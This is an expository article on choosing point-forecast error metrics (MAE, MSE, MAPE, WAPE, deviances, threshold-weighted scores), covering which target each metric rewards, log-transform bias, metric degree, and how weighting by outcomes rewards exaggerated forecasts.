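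Products that seldom sell are an extreme case. Kolassa notes in a statistics forum answer that if a product has at least a 50% chance of selling nothing, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. Suppose a shop sells an average of 0.6 units of a product a day, and daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The shop sells none on 55% of days, so the best daily forecast under MAE is zero. If it adds up 30 of these forecasts to decide its monthly order, it will order nothing, although it expects to sell 18 units.

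Kolassa's commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through the problem for two products with the same skewed distribution, a gamma with a mean of 2. The table compares the sum of the best forecasts for each product with the best forecast of their total.

| Metric | Best forecast for each product | Sum of the two | Best for the total, uncorrelated | Best for the total, correlation 0.78 | Best for the total, correlation −0.66 |
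|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Under MAPE, the best forecast of total sales is almost twice the sum of the separate forecasts when the two products' sales are uncorrelated. The gap is smaller with a strong positive correlation because the products usually have high sales at the same time, so the total is nearly as skewed as its parts. With a negative correlation, the products' sales offset each other, which makes the total more symmetric and moves its best forecast closer to the mean.

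Forecasts are coherent if the lower levels add up to the levels above. According to the commentary, squared error is the only sensible metric for coherent forecasts unless the predictive distributions are symmetric. WAPE is no better than MAE here because it is a rescaled MAE. A company that wants forecasts that add up and also the lowest possible WAPE for each product needs two different sets of forecasts.

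But the forecasts don't always need to add up. The 95% quantile of total demand is almost always lower than the sum of the separate 95% quantiles, since several sites rarely have their highest demand at once. A treasury that pools the cash of several branches should therefore forecast a quantile of the pooled payments rather than add up the branches' quantiles. The commentary suggests forecasting the joint distribution of all the series and then taking whatever number each decision needs. This would solve the problem in principle, but the commentary concedes that methods for evaluating joint distributions are still at an early stage.

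### Getting the right number out of a model

The simplest way to forecast a chosen target is to train the model on a metric that is consistent for that target. Training adjusts a model to minimise an error score on past data, called the training loss. Kelly (2024), in *Mean Squared Error vs Mean Absolute Error*, explains that a model with no useful inputs learns to predict the average of its training data if it minimises squared error, and the median if it minimises absolute error. With nine past payments of 1,000 and one of 20,000, minimising squared error would give a forecast of 2,900, and minimising absolute error would give 1,000. A model with useful inputs learns the mean or median for each kind of case.

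scikit-learn recommends using the same consistent metric for training and evaluation. Many comparisons ignore this. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models by MAE after training only the proposed new model on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error. The new model may then win simply because it is the only one that reports medians.

A model that produces a full predictive distribution doesn't need retraining for each metric. Many models represent the distribution by a set of simulated outcomes. If a model simulates five payments of 40, 70, 100, 150 and 400, the forecast to report under MSE is their average, 152, and the forecast under MAE is the middle value, 100. For MAPE, each value gets a weight of one divided by the value, and the forecast is the value at which the running total of the weights passes half of their sum, which here is 70. A real application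 would need far more than five simulations, especially for the mean, which depends heavily on rare large values.

Other models report only a few quantiles, often the nine from 10% to 90%. These include the median but not the mean, and averaging them is a poor way to estimate the mean. For the lognormal payment with a mean of 164.9, the nine quantiles average 133, which is 19% too low. The average ignores how far payments can rise above the 90% quantile of 360. A company that needs the mean should use the model to produce simulated outcomes or more quantiles in the upper tail, or fit a distribution to the quantiles it has.

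### The log-transform trap

Analysts often train models on the logarithm of a skewed amount, because the logarithms are closer to a bell curve and a few huge values no longer dominate the training. They then convert each forecast back by taking its exponential, which can change the target without anyone noticing.

A model that minimises squared error on the logarithms predicts the mean of the logarithm. For the lognormal payment, that mean is the logarithm of 100, and converting it back gives 100, the median payment. The mean payment is 164.9, so the forecast total over many such payments will be 39% too low. The forecaster may mistake the median forecast for a mean because the model was trained on squared error.

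The conversion preserves medians because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes. It doesn't preserve means, because the exponential of the average logarithm is lower than the ordinary average unless all the values are equal (Jensen's inequality). The converted forecast isn't always a median either, since that also requires the logarithms to be symmetric. For the customer who pays 1,000 or 20,000, a model trained on logarithms would forecast 1,349, which is neither the mean nor the median.

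If the logarithms are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, multiplying the converted forecast by e^(σ²/2) gives the mean. Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) derives an approximate correction that also works for other transformations. For logarithms, it multiplies the forecast by 1 + σ²/2. This is very accurate when σ is 0.2, but when σ is 1, it raises a converted forecast of 100 to only 150, which is 9% below the correct mean of 164.9.

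Software packages handle this step differently. Many functions in the older R package "forecast" returned the uncorrected median, according to Hyndsight, whereas the newer R package fable automatically applies the approximate correction and returns means. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes an option to produce either the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error or the one with the lowest expected squared error from the same transformed model. Two analysts with the same data and model could therefore report quite different forecasts.

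*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) reports that Amazon's forecasts of demand for devices such as Kindles and Echo speakers were persistently too low when the models were trained on the logarithm of sales. This happened with all five types of model, from linear regression to neural networks, and across regions and devices. The errors averaged close to zero on the logarithmic scale, and the shortfall appeared only after the conversion back to units.

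One standard correction is to divide each past actual by its converted forecast, average these ratios and multiply new forecasts by the result. At Amazon, this removed up to half of the bias. Some bias remained because the correction applies the same factor to every forecast, but items with high sales needed a larger one, so More calculated a separate factor for each range of forecasts. In one example, the factor was 1.015 for forecasts below about 7 units and 1.687 for forecasts above about 3,000, which means the uncorrected forecasts were nearly right for the smallest values and about 41% too low for the largest. A company that cares about large values should check for this pattern by comparing total forecasts with total actuals separately for small and large forecasts.

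For one device in one region, the separate factors cut the percentage error 12 weeks ahead from 39% to 25%. Raising the forecasts lowered this error even though MAPE favours low forecasts. The likely reason is that Amazon usually monitors these models by region and type of device, and accurate totals at that level require forecasts of the mean. The corrections were not always the best option, possibly because some ranges contained too little data.

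Training directly on sales avoids the conversion. Doing so with squared error worked badly at Amazon, where sales are highly skewed and peak on days such as Black Friday. Tweedie deviance, which is also consistent for the mean, gave the best results of the methods trained directly on sales.

### Benchmarks that score medians

Forecasting benchmarks published in 2026 often score medians. In *WHATIF-BENCH*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) test how well models forecast the effects of events in simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. They score point forecasts with WAPE, computed on each model's median forecast. They prompt large language models for the median because asking for many quantiles produced answers that were too long or badly formatted. The prompt therefore requests the same kind of forecast that the metric rewards, as Gneiting recommends.

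*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) is a live comparison of next-day forecasts for European electricity prices, wind and solar power, and electricity demand. It ranks models by MAE and acknowledges that this favours the median. Most of the foundation models it tests (general forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series) report medians. The TimesFM models report means, as do the models that the benchmark's operators fitted on squared error.

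Genov and colleagues also publish RMSE scores, which reward forecasting the mean. Over the same period, the MAE of their main LightGBM model, a set of decision trees fitted on squared error, was about 7% higher than that of the foundation model t0-gamma, but its RMSE was only 1% higher. Part of the MAE gap may therefore come from forecasting the mean rather than from having less information about tomorrow's prices and weather.

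These rankings are a fair guide for users who need medians. A company that needs totals should use the RMSE column and check whether its chosen model outputs the mean or the median.

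## How much each metric counts large values

After a company decides what its forecasts should estimate, it has to choose how much more a miss on a large value should count than the same percentage miss on a small one. Despite the "weighted" in its name, WAPE gives large values no more weight than MAE does, so model B ranked last on both metrics on the ten transactions.

### Why WAPE and MAE rank models alike

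The link between the two metrics follows from weighting each percentage error by its actual. For positive actuals, the weighted average is

Σ [y × |f − y| / y] / Σ y = Σ |f − y| / Σ y = WAPE

The y that multiplies each percentage error cancels the y that divides it. Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by the number of cases gives

WAPE = MAE / (mean of the actuals)

Model B misses the nine small transactions by 40% and the large one by 5%. Weighting these percentages by the actuals gives (9 × 1,000 × 40% + 20,000 × 5%) / 29,000 = 15.9%. Dividing B's MAE of 460 by the mean actual of 2,900 also gives 15.9%. The mean actual is 2,900 for all three models, so dividing each MAE by it cannot change how the models rank.

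WAPE gives large values more weight than MAPE does. The transaction of 20,000 has 10% of the weight in MAPE and 69% in WAPE. But WAPE adds no emphasis compared with MAE, so a company that switches from MAE to WAPE to predict its large transactions better will pick the same model as before. In *Lessons Learned Applying Deep Learning Approaches to Forecasting Complex Seasonal Behavior*, Karl, Wisnowski and Petropoulos (2023) judge forecasts of calls to a financial company by WAPE but train their neural networks on absolute error, because the denominator of WAPE is the same for every forecast.

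MAE and WAPE can rank models differently when the models are scored on different actuals. Suppose one model has an MAE of 100 in January, when sales average 1,000, and another has an MAE of 150 in December, when sales average 2,000. The January model has the lower MAE but the higher WAPE, at 10% against 7.5%. Neither comparison is fair, since one month may be harder to predict than the other.

A single model's WAPE can also change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Rombouts and colleagues warn that the metric is sensitive to trends and seasons because it assumes a stable mean. In an extreme case from their data, orders in one delivery area, Bolton Central, fell in June 2023 from about 1/15 of Manchester's total to about 1/250, with no visible break in the city's total. An error of one order in that area therefore adds roughly 17 times as much to a WAPE computed after the drop as to one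 computed over an equally long period before it.

The way software computes WAPE can also keep it from being proportional to MAE. By default, the R forecasting package mlr3forecast computes WAPE separately for each test fold, using that fold's own denominator, and then averages the results.

### The degree of a metric

Metrics differ in how quickly the score grows with the size of the values. Gneiting calls an error score S homogeneous of order b if multiplying the forecast and the actual by the same positive number c multiplies the score by c to the power b:

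S(c × f, c × y) = c^b × S(f, y)

The power b is the degree of the metric. Setting c to 1/y and rearranging gives

S(f, y) = y^b × S(f/y, 1)

The score for a case is the size of the actual value raised to the power b, times a penalty that depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. A forecast that is 10% too low has the same ratio for a small transaction as for a large one, so the degree b alone determines how much more the error on the large transaction counts.

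| Score for one case | Degree | 10% miss on 1,000 | 10% miss on 20,000 | Large miss relative to small | Large transaction's share of the total if all ten misses are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 400 times | 98% |
| Absolute error | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times | 69% |
| Percentage error | 0 | 10% | 10% | equal | 10% |

A metric's units can be a misleading guide to how much it counts large values. RMSE is in dollars, like MAE, but it squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more. WAPE is a percentage, like MAPE, but its numerator is the sum of the absolute errors, so it counts large values exactly as MAE does.

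MSE gives little weight to a call centre's quiet periods. For equal percentage misses, a half-hour with 20 times as many calls counts 400 times as much. Karl and colleagues therefore get the direction wrong when they avoid MSE because it would give "undue focus to the low call volume periods" at the start and end of each day. Their objection applies to MAPE. Moving from MSE to WAPE gives quiet periods more weight, though WAPE may still be the right metric for a call centre if every misforecast call costs the same.

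In practice, percentage errors are usually smaller for large totals. In Karl and colleagues' results, one statistical model had an average WAPE of 8.4% for a group of about 930,000 calls and 20.9% for a group of about 24,000. If calls arrive independently at a known rate, the typical error grows with the square root of the volume, so a half-hour with 20 times the calls has an error about 4.5 times as large. It adds 20 times as much to MSE and about 4.5 times as much to MAE, but less than a quarter as much to MAPE. Busy periods therefore still count more than quiet ones under MSE, but by less than they would if percentage errors were equal.

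### Changing the degree without changing the target

When a few extreme values dominate the MSE, analysts often switch to absolute or percentage errors. Researchers who forecast the variance of asset returns did this to reduce the influence of extreme days. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that the switch made large values count less but also changed which forecast scores best, so the researchers could end up selecting worse forecasts of the variance. Patton examines nine metrics from this field, using the squared daily return as the actual value. If returns follow a bell curve, the best forecast ranges from about a quarter of the true variance under one metric to three times the true variance under another.

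Metrics of the same degree can have very different targets. All six scores in the next table have degree 0, so a 10% miss counts the same on a small payment as on a large one. The table gives the best forecast under each score for the lognormal payment from the previous section, which has a median of 100 and a mean of 164.9. The targets for the squared and relative versions follow from formulas Gneiting gives.

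| Score of degree 0 | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared percentage error, (f − y)² / y² | 22.3 |
| Percentage error | 36.8 |
| Log error | 100 |
| Gamma deviance | 164.9 |
| Relative error (divides by the forecast) | 271.8 |
| Squared relative error, (f − y)² / f² | 448.2 |

A company that wants the mean but less emphasis on large values therefore needs a score that keeps the mean as its target. Patton derived a family of such scores, one for each degree b. For positive values, the formula is

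S(f, y) = (y^b − f^b) / (b(b − 1)) − f^(b−1) × (y − f) / (b − 1)

It has two special cases, where the general formula would divide by zero:

- Degree 1: y × ln(y/f) − y + f
- Degree 0: y/f − ln(y/f) − 1

The formula gives half the squared error at degree 2, half the Poisson deviance at degree 1, and half the gamma deviance, which volatility researchers call QLIKE, at degree 0. According to Gneiting, the formula's scores and their constant multiples are the only scores of their type for the mean that have a degree.

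They share a target because of how the score changes as the forecast rises. For every b, the slope is f^(b−2) × (f − y). Averaging over the possible outcomes replaces y with their mean, m, and gives f^(b−2) × (f − m). This is negative when the forecast is below the mean and positive when it is above, so the expected score is lowest at the mean for every b. The factor f^(b−2) changes how much each case counts, but it depends only on the forecast, so it is the same for every possible outcome of that case. MAPE has a different target because it divides by the outcome.

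The median has a similar family with a simpler explanation. Squaring positive values preserves the median, just as taking logarithms does. The absolute difference between the transformed forecast and the transformed actual is therefore lowest, on average, when the forecast is the median. This gives three scores:

- Degree 2: |f² − y²|
- Degree 1: |f − y|
- Degree 0: |ln f − ln y|

For nonnegative values, the absolute error between the squares of the forecast f and the actual y equals |f − y| × (f + y), so the same absolute error counts more when f and y are large. Squaring also works for quantiles. A treasury that needs the 80% quantile can apply quantile loss to the squares of its forecasts and actuals. This raises the degree of the loss from 1 to 2, and the 80% quantile is still the target.

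A company can thus choose the target and the degree separately. The table shows the three models' scores on the ten transactions for six combinations of target and degree.

| Target | Degree | Average score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | Squared error | 1,602,250 | 244,000 | 261,000 | B |
| Mean | 1 | Poisson deviance | 94.9 | 204.7 | 53.5 | C |
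| Mean | 0 | Gamma deviance | 0.008 | 0.281 | 0.049 | A |
| Median | 2 | Absolute difference of squares | 14,487,750 | 4,476,000 | 6,099,000 | B |
| Median | 1 | Absolute error | 445 | 460 | 330 | C |
| Median | 0 | Log error | 0.068 | 0.465 | 0.209 | A |

For both targets, B scores best at degree 2, C at degree 1 and A at degree 0. The degree changes the ranking because A does poorly on the large transaction and B does poorly on the small ones. A forecaster who knew the true mean for every case would have the lowest expected score in all three of the mean's rows, whatever the degree.

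Poisson deviance accepts actuals of zero but needs positive forecasts. Gamma deviance and log error need both to be positive, so they can't be used for products that sometimes sell nothing. Both deviances also penalise a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual is 1,000, the gamma deviance is 0.61 for a forecast of 500 but 0.14 for a forecast of 1,500. The best forecast under either deviance is still the mean, because outcomes far above the forecast are penalised heavily but, in a skewed distribution, are also rare. Squared error is the only score for the mean that penalises equal misses in both directions equally.

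### From a cost ratio to a degree

The degree follows from the user's answer to the earlier question of how much more a 10% miss costs on a transaction of 20,000 than on one of 1,000. If the answer is k times as much, then 20^b = k, which gives

b = ln k / ln 20

An answer of 100 gives a degree of about 1.54. No standard metric has that degree, but the formulas above still work. For the median, the score at any positive degree b is |f^b − y^b|.

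Scoring the ten transactions at many degrees shows where the winner changes:

| Target | A wins if the cost ratio is | C wins if it is | B wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | below about 10 | about 10 to 350 | above about 350 |
| Median | below about 11 | about 11 to 64 | above about 64 |

B's lower MSE is a reason to choose B only if the company believes that a miss on the large transaction is more than 350 times as bad as the same percentage miss on a small one. A company that calls large transactions "very important" may have a ratio of 50 or 100 in mind. If so, and if its target is the mean, it should choose C.

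At a ratio of 100, C wins on the scores for the mean and B wins on the scores for the median, because the two families penalise percentage misses differently. For moderate misses, the scores for the mean grow roughly with the square of the percentage miss, so B's 40% misses on the small transactions count heavily. The scores for the median grow roughly in proportion to the percentage miss. Two metrics with the same degree can therefore rank models differently.

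### Degree 0 in insurance

Insurers face this choice when they predict the cost of claims. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) work through an example with about 82,000 workers' compensation claims in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries. The average claim in their training data costs about 13,000, but 40% of claims cost less than 461. They forecast the mean, which insurers need for pricing and for estimating the expected cost of a whole portfolio. They chose gamma deviance, which has degree 0, to compare models.

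At any degree, converting the amounts to another currency multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. They give this as one reason for degree 0, but it does not favour degree 0 because it is also true of MSE.

Their statistical reason is stronger. At a high degree, a few huge claims can dominate the average, which makes it hard to tell a better model from a lucky one. Fissler and colleagues argue that tests for differences between models tend to be more powerful when the score matches the distribution of the data, and the gamma distribution is a plausible fit for skewed claims. However, a gamma score counts a 10% error on a claim of 200 as much as one on a claim of 200,000, which involves 1,000 times as much money. The guide therefore advises anyone who knows the cost of errors to use that cost as the score, and to consider statistical properties only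 when the cost is unknown.

| Model | Average gamma deviance on test claims |
|---|---|
| Same forecast for every claim | 5.04 |
| Regression fitted with Poisson deviance | 3.95 |
| Regression fitted with gamma deviance | 3.68 |
| Boosted decision trees, corrected for bias | 3.50 |

The boosted trees still ranked first over a wide range of degrees, so an insurer choosing among these models would not need to settle on an exact degree. The Poisson regression did well near degree 1 and fell behind at lower degrees, as expected of a model trained on a score of degree 1.

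Software often takes a "Tweedie power" instead of a degree. The degree is 2 minus the power, so raising the power gives large values less weight. At a power of 3, the degree is −1, and forecasting 2 when the actual value is 1 scores ten times as badly as forecasting 20 when the actual value is 10.

### One name, several formulas

Rombouts and colleagues list "weighted average percentage error" and "MAD/Mean ratio" as other names for the standard WAPE. MAD stands for mean absolute deviation, a synonym for MAE, so the last name is the most informative because it shows that WAPE is MAE divided by the mean.

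The name WMAPE is ambiguous. Many authors use it for WAPE, but SAS's *Weighted Model Comparison Selection Criteria* defines the two with different formulas. Its WMAPE computes a MAPE for each series, such as each product, then averages them, weighting each by the series' mean volume. High-volume products therefore count more than low-volume ones, but within a product, a busy week counts no more than a quiet one. For a single product, the weight cancels, so WMAPE equals MAPE.

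In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) use "wMAPE" for yet another metric. They add 1 to each actual before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero when a product has no sales, and then take a simple average. Even "MAPE" is ambiguous, since Patton notes that some volatility researchers use it for an error divided by the forecast.

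Suppose a product sells 10 units in one week and 190 in the next, and the forecasts were 20 and 180. Both errors are 10 units, but the published formulas give very different percentages:

| Name and source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WAPE, standard formula | (10 + 10) / (10 + 190) | 10.0% |
| "MAPE" in some volatility research, as Patton reports | average of 10/20 and 10/180 | 27.8% |
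| "wMAPE" in Eck and colleagues | average of 10/11 and 10/191 | 48.1% |
| "WMAPE" in SAS, for one product | average of 10/10 and 10/190 | 52.6% |

The degree of Eck and colleagues' formula varies with how much a product sells. When sales are far above one unit a day, the 1 added to the denominator hardly matters and the score is close to a percentage error, which has degree 0. The denominator is close to 1 when sales are far below one unit a day, so the score is nearly an absolute error, which has degree 1. The result also depends on the unit of time. An actual of 0.5 units a day and a forecast of 1 give an error of 33%, but the same quantities per week, 3.5 and 7, give 78%.

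Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual also reverses which errors count more. Forecasting half the actual then gives an error of 100% and forecasting double gives 50%, whereas the usual MAPE gives 50% and 100%. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* mistakenly claims that MAPE penalises low forecasts more. That would be correct for this version, but the paper's own formula divides by the actual.

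The mistake is easy to make because, for a given actual value, MAPE penalises high and low forecasts equally if they miss by the same amount. If a phone sells for 2,000 zloty, forecasts of 1,000 and 3,000 both have an error of 50%. The heavier penalty on high forecasts appears when the same forecast is compared with different outcomes. A forecast of 2,000 has an error of 100% if the phone sells for 1,000 but only 33% if it sells for 3,000. Symmetric MAPE, which the paper also reports, divides by the average of forecast and actual. If the phone sells for 2,000, the error is 67% for a forecast of 1,000 and 40% for a forecast of 3,000, so despite its name, symmetric MAPE penalises the low forecast more.

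## Giving large values extra weight without rewarding exaggerated forecasts

Raising the degree of a metric makes large values count more, but gradually over the whole range. A company may care about one part of the range, such as payments above 5,000, because only those strain its cash. It could compute its usual metric on only the payments that turned out to be above 5,000, or multiply each error by the actual value. Both shortcuts change the target, and the forecasts that score best can be far too high.

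### What the shortcuts reward

The customer in the earlier example pays 1,000 with probability 90% and 20,000 with probability 10%. If the company scores only payments above 5,000, its forecast for this customer counts only when the payment is 20,000. The best forecast is therefore 20,000 under MSE, MAE and MAPE, and would still be 20,000 if the chance of the large payment were one in a million.

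Multiplying by the actual takes some account of the small payment, but not much. With absolute errors, each unit added to a forecast between 1,000 and 20,000 adds 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 to the expected score and removes 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000, so the best forecast is again 20,000. With squared errors, the best forecast is the expected value of y² divided by the expected value of y:

(0.9 × 1,000² + 0.1 × 20,000²) / 2,900 ≈ 14,100

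This is almost five times the mean payment of 2,900.

A theorem by Gneiting covers both shortcuts. If a metric is consistent for some feature of a distribution, such as the mean, then multiplying each error score by a weight w(y) that depends on the actual value makes it consistent for the same feature of a different distribution. In that distribution, each outcome's probability is multiplied by w(y), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With w(y) = y, the customer's probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 31% and 69%. The new distribution has a mean of 14,100 and a median of 20,000. Scoring only the large payments corresponds to a weight of one above 5,000 and zero below, which raises the probability of the large payment to 100%. MAPE is absolute error with a weight of 1/y, so it biases forecasts downward instead.

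The table also gives the best forecasts for the lognormal payment with a median of 100 and a mean of 164.9. Here, a payment counts as large if it is above 500, which happens about 5% of the time.

| Metric | Best forecast for the customer | Best forecast for the lognormal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1,000 | 100 |
| Squared error | 2,900 | 164.9 |
| Absolute error × actual | 20,000 | 271.8 |
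| Squared error × actual | 14,100 | 448.2 |
| Absolute error, large outcomes only | 20,000 | 688 |
| Squared error, large outcomes only | 20,000 | 831 |

The lognormal payment has a 93% chance of falling below 448.2. Multiplying the error by the actual value leads to the same best forecasts as dividing by the forecast, which is what relative error and squared relative error do.

### The forecaster's dilemma

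In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show how evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecaster look good. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The unconditional forecaster always reported zero, the long-run average. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

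| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MSE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% | MSE, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. A forecaster who expects attention only after a disaster therefore has to choose between forecasting honestly and earning a good reputation. Lerch and colleagues find this selective attention to disasters throughout public debate, for example in the praise for economists who had predicted the 2007/08 financial crisis. Few people checked how often the same economists had predicted crises that did not happen.

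A company can end up with exaggerated forecasts without anyone intending it. If it tries 50 models and keeps the one with the lowest error on last year's large payments, it will tend to pick one that forecasts too high. The risk is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulations, the perfect forecaster ranked first even on the extreme outcomes once the predictable part of the outcome was large enough.

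One study found that AI weather models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. The researchers concluded that the models could not extrapolate beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean would show this pattern, because the study looked only at cases that had turned out extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also attribute many of the reported weaknesses to unsuitable evaluation, specifically to comparing point forecasts with different targets.

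Van Velthoven and colleagues then compared AI models that produce predictive distributions with the main European physics-based system. Their most extreme test covered two-day forecasts of heat at least two local standard deviations above the old record. The physics-based system predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and Google's WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two thirds as often. WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based system on the 28 cases in which the heat occurred, but 61% better on a score that emphasised the same extreme range and included every case.

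### Checking for bias: group by forecast

Companies often make a similar mistake when they check whether a model is biased for large values. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, asks what an ideal forecast should have been, on average, for grocery items that sold 1,234 times in a day. The right answer is usually lower than 1,234, although most people would give that number. Items reach the top of the sales list partly because they sell well in general and partly because of luck that day, which no forecaster can predict.

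The earlier example of 100 customers, ten of whom make the large payment, shows how misleading it can be to group forecasts by the actual outcome. Suppose a model correctly forecasts the mean of 2,900 for each customer. An analyst who groups the customers by what they paid will find that the forecasts were 86% too low for the large payments and 190% too high for the small ones. The analyst can't correct this by raising the high forecasts and lowering the low ones, because all the forecasts are the same. An analyst who groups the customers by forecast will find a single group, whose average forecast and average payment are both 2,900.

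For example, any positive forecast for an item that sold nothing was too high. Tichy therefore recommends grouping the cases into ranges by forecast and comparing the average forecast with the average actual value in each range. Narrow ranges give more detail but contain fewer cases, so their averages are noisier. The correction factors that More calculated for Amazon, one for each range of forecasts, follow this principle.

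Grouping by forecast works well for checking one model for bias, but not for ranking several models on large values. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) describes a weather agency that wants to compare two systems, A and B, on hours of heavy rain, using squared error. If the agency selects the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's operators can look at A's forecast and add an hour to the test by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect this to score better than A. If the agency selects hours by A's forecasts alone, A's operators can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

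### Weights fixed in advance

A weight won't reward exaggerated forecasts if the company sets it before the outcome is known and applies it to every model. For example, the company could multiply each customer's error by what that customer paid last year. This weight doesn't depend on what the customer pays this year, so it leaves the best forecast for that customer unchanged and affects only how much the customer's error counts relative to others.

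In the ten-transaction example, suppose each customer paid the same amount last year as this year, so the weights are 1,000 for nine of them and 20,000 for the tenth. The weighted averages of the absolute errors are 2,774 for model A, 814 for model B and 1,097 for model C, so model B now ranks first. A 10% miss on the large customer counts 400 times as much as a 10% miss on a small one, as it does under MSE, but the target is still the median.

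Contract values, credit limits and customer categories can serve as weights in the same way, but they don't reflect unexpected changes. A customer who paid 1,000 last year and 50,000 this year still gets a small customer's weight, even though this may be the payment the company most needed to foresee.

Weighting errors by each model's own forecast can favor a worse model, even though a forecast is also known before the outcome. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) give an example in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*. The true mean of each case lies between 0 and 1, and cases with higher means are also more variable. They multiply each squared error by the rank of the forecast, from 0 for the model's lowest to 1 for its highest. A perfect model, which reports the true mean every time, scores 4/3. A model that reports one minus the true mean ranks the cases in exactly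 the reverse order, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 5/6.

The backward model scores best because it gives the most variable cases its lowest forecasts, and therefore almost no weight. When the weights come from a model's own forecasts, those forecasts affect how much its errors count. If the company wants to use forecasts as weights, it should take them from one fixed source, such as last year's model, and use the same weights for all the models it compares.

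### Threshold weighting

Lerch and colleagues wrote that there was no obvious way to emphasise extremes when scoring point forecasts without running into the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart later found a way, which splits each error at a threshold instead of selecting which cases to score.

Absolute error is the easier case. If the threshold is a, replace every forecast and every actual below a with a, and then take the absolute error as usual:

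upper part = |max(f, a) − max(y, a)|

One way to emphasise large values is to replace any forecast or actual below a threshold with the threshold itself, then take the absolute error. This counts only the part of the gap between forecast and actual that lies above the threshold. For a forecast f of 3,000, an actual y of 8,000 and a threshold a of 5,000, the upper part is 3,000. The lower part, |min(f, a) − min(y, a)|, is the remaining 2,000. The two parts always add up to the ordinary absolute error, and both are consistent for the median. Quantile loss applied to the same replaced values is consistent for the chosen quantile, so a treasury could use it to emphasise large payments while still forecasting the 80% quantile.

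The table adds a fourth model to the ten transactions, one that forecasts 20,000 every time.

| Average absolute error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Always 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten transactions (MAE) | 445 | 460 | 330 | 17,100 |
| Only the transaction above 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Upper part for all ten, threshold 5,000 | 400 | 100 | 150 | 13,500 |

Scoring only the large transaction makes the constant forecast look perfect. The upper part also includes the constant forecast's nine false alarms, each of which adds 15,000, so that forecast ranks last and model B ranks first.

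Squared error needs a different formula. Squaring the difference between max(f, a) and max(y, a) looks like the natural counterpart, but its best forecast for the customer who pays 1,000 or 20,000 would be 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 6,500, more than twice the mean. Taggart's formula for the upper part is

(y − a)² × [y ≥ a] − (f − a)² × [f ≥ a] − 2(y − f)(f − a) × [f ≥ a]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Working through the four possible cases gives simpler expressions:

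| Position of forecast and actual | Upper part | Lower part |
|---|---|---|
| Both below the threshold | 0 | (f − y)² |
| Both at or above it | (f − y)² | 0 |
| Forecast below, actual at or above | (y − a)² | (f − y)² − (y − a)² |
| Forecast at or above, actual below | (f − y)² − (a − y)² | (a − y)² |

Both parts are consistent for the mean, and they add up to the squared error. For the customer, with a threshold of 5,000, the expected upper part is 22.5 million if the forecast is the mean of 2,900, about 144 million if it is 14,100, and 310.5 million if it is 20,000. Exaggerating the forecast therefore no longer improves the expected score.

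Taggart tested the split, with a threshold of 10, on 10,000 simulated cases. The standard deviation of System A's errors rose from about 0.4 for actual values well below 10 to about 3.6 for values well above it. System B's errors had a standard deviation of 2 throughout.

| Average score | System A | System B | 95% confidence interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
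| Lower part | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
| Upper part | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

Systems A and B have almost the same MSE, and the difference is not statistically significant. But A is clearly better below the threshold and B is clearly better above it. Taggart suggests using A when both forecasts are below 10, B when both are above 10, and perhaps their average when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of 10.

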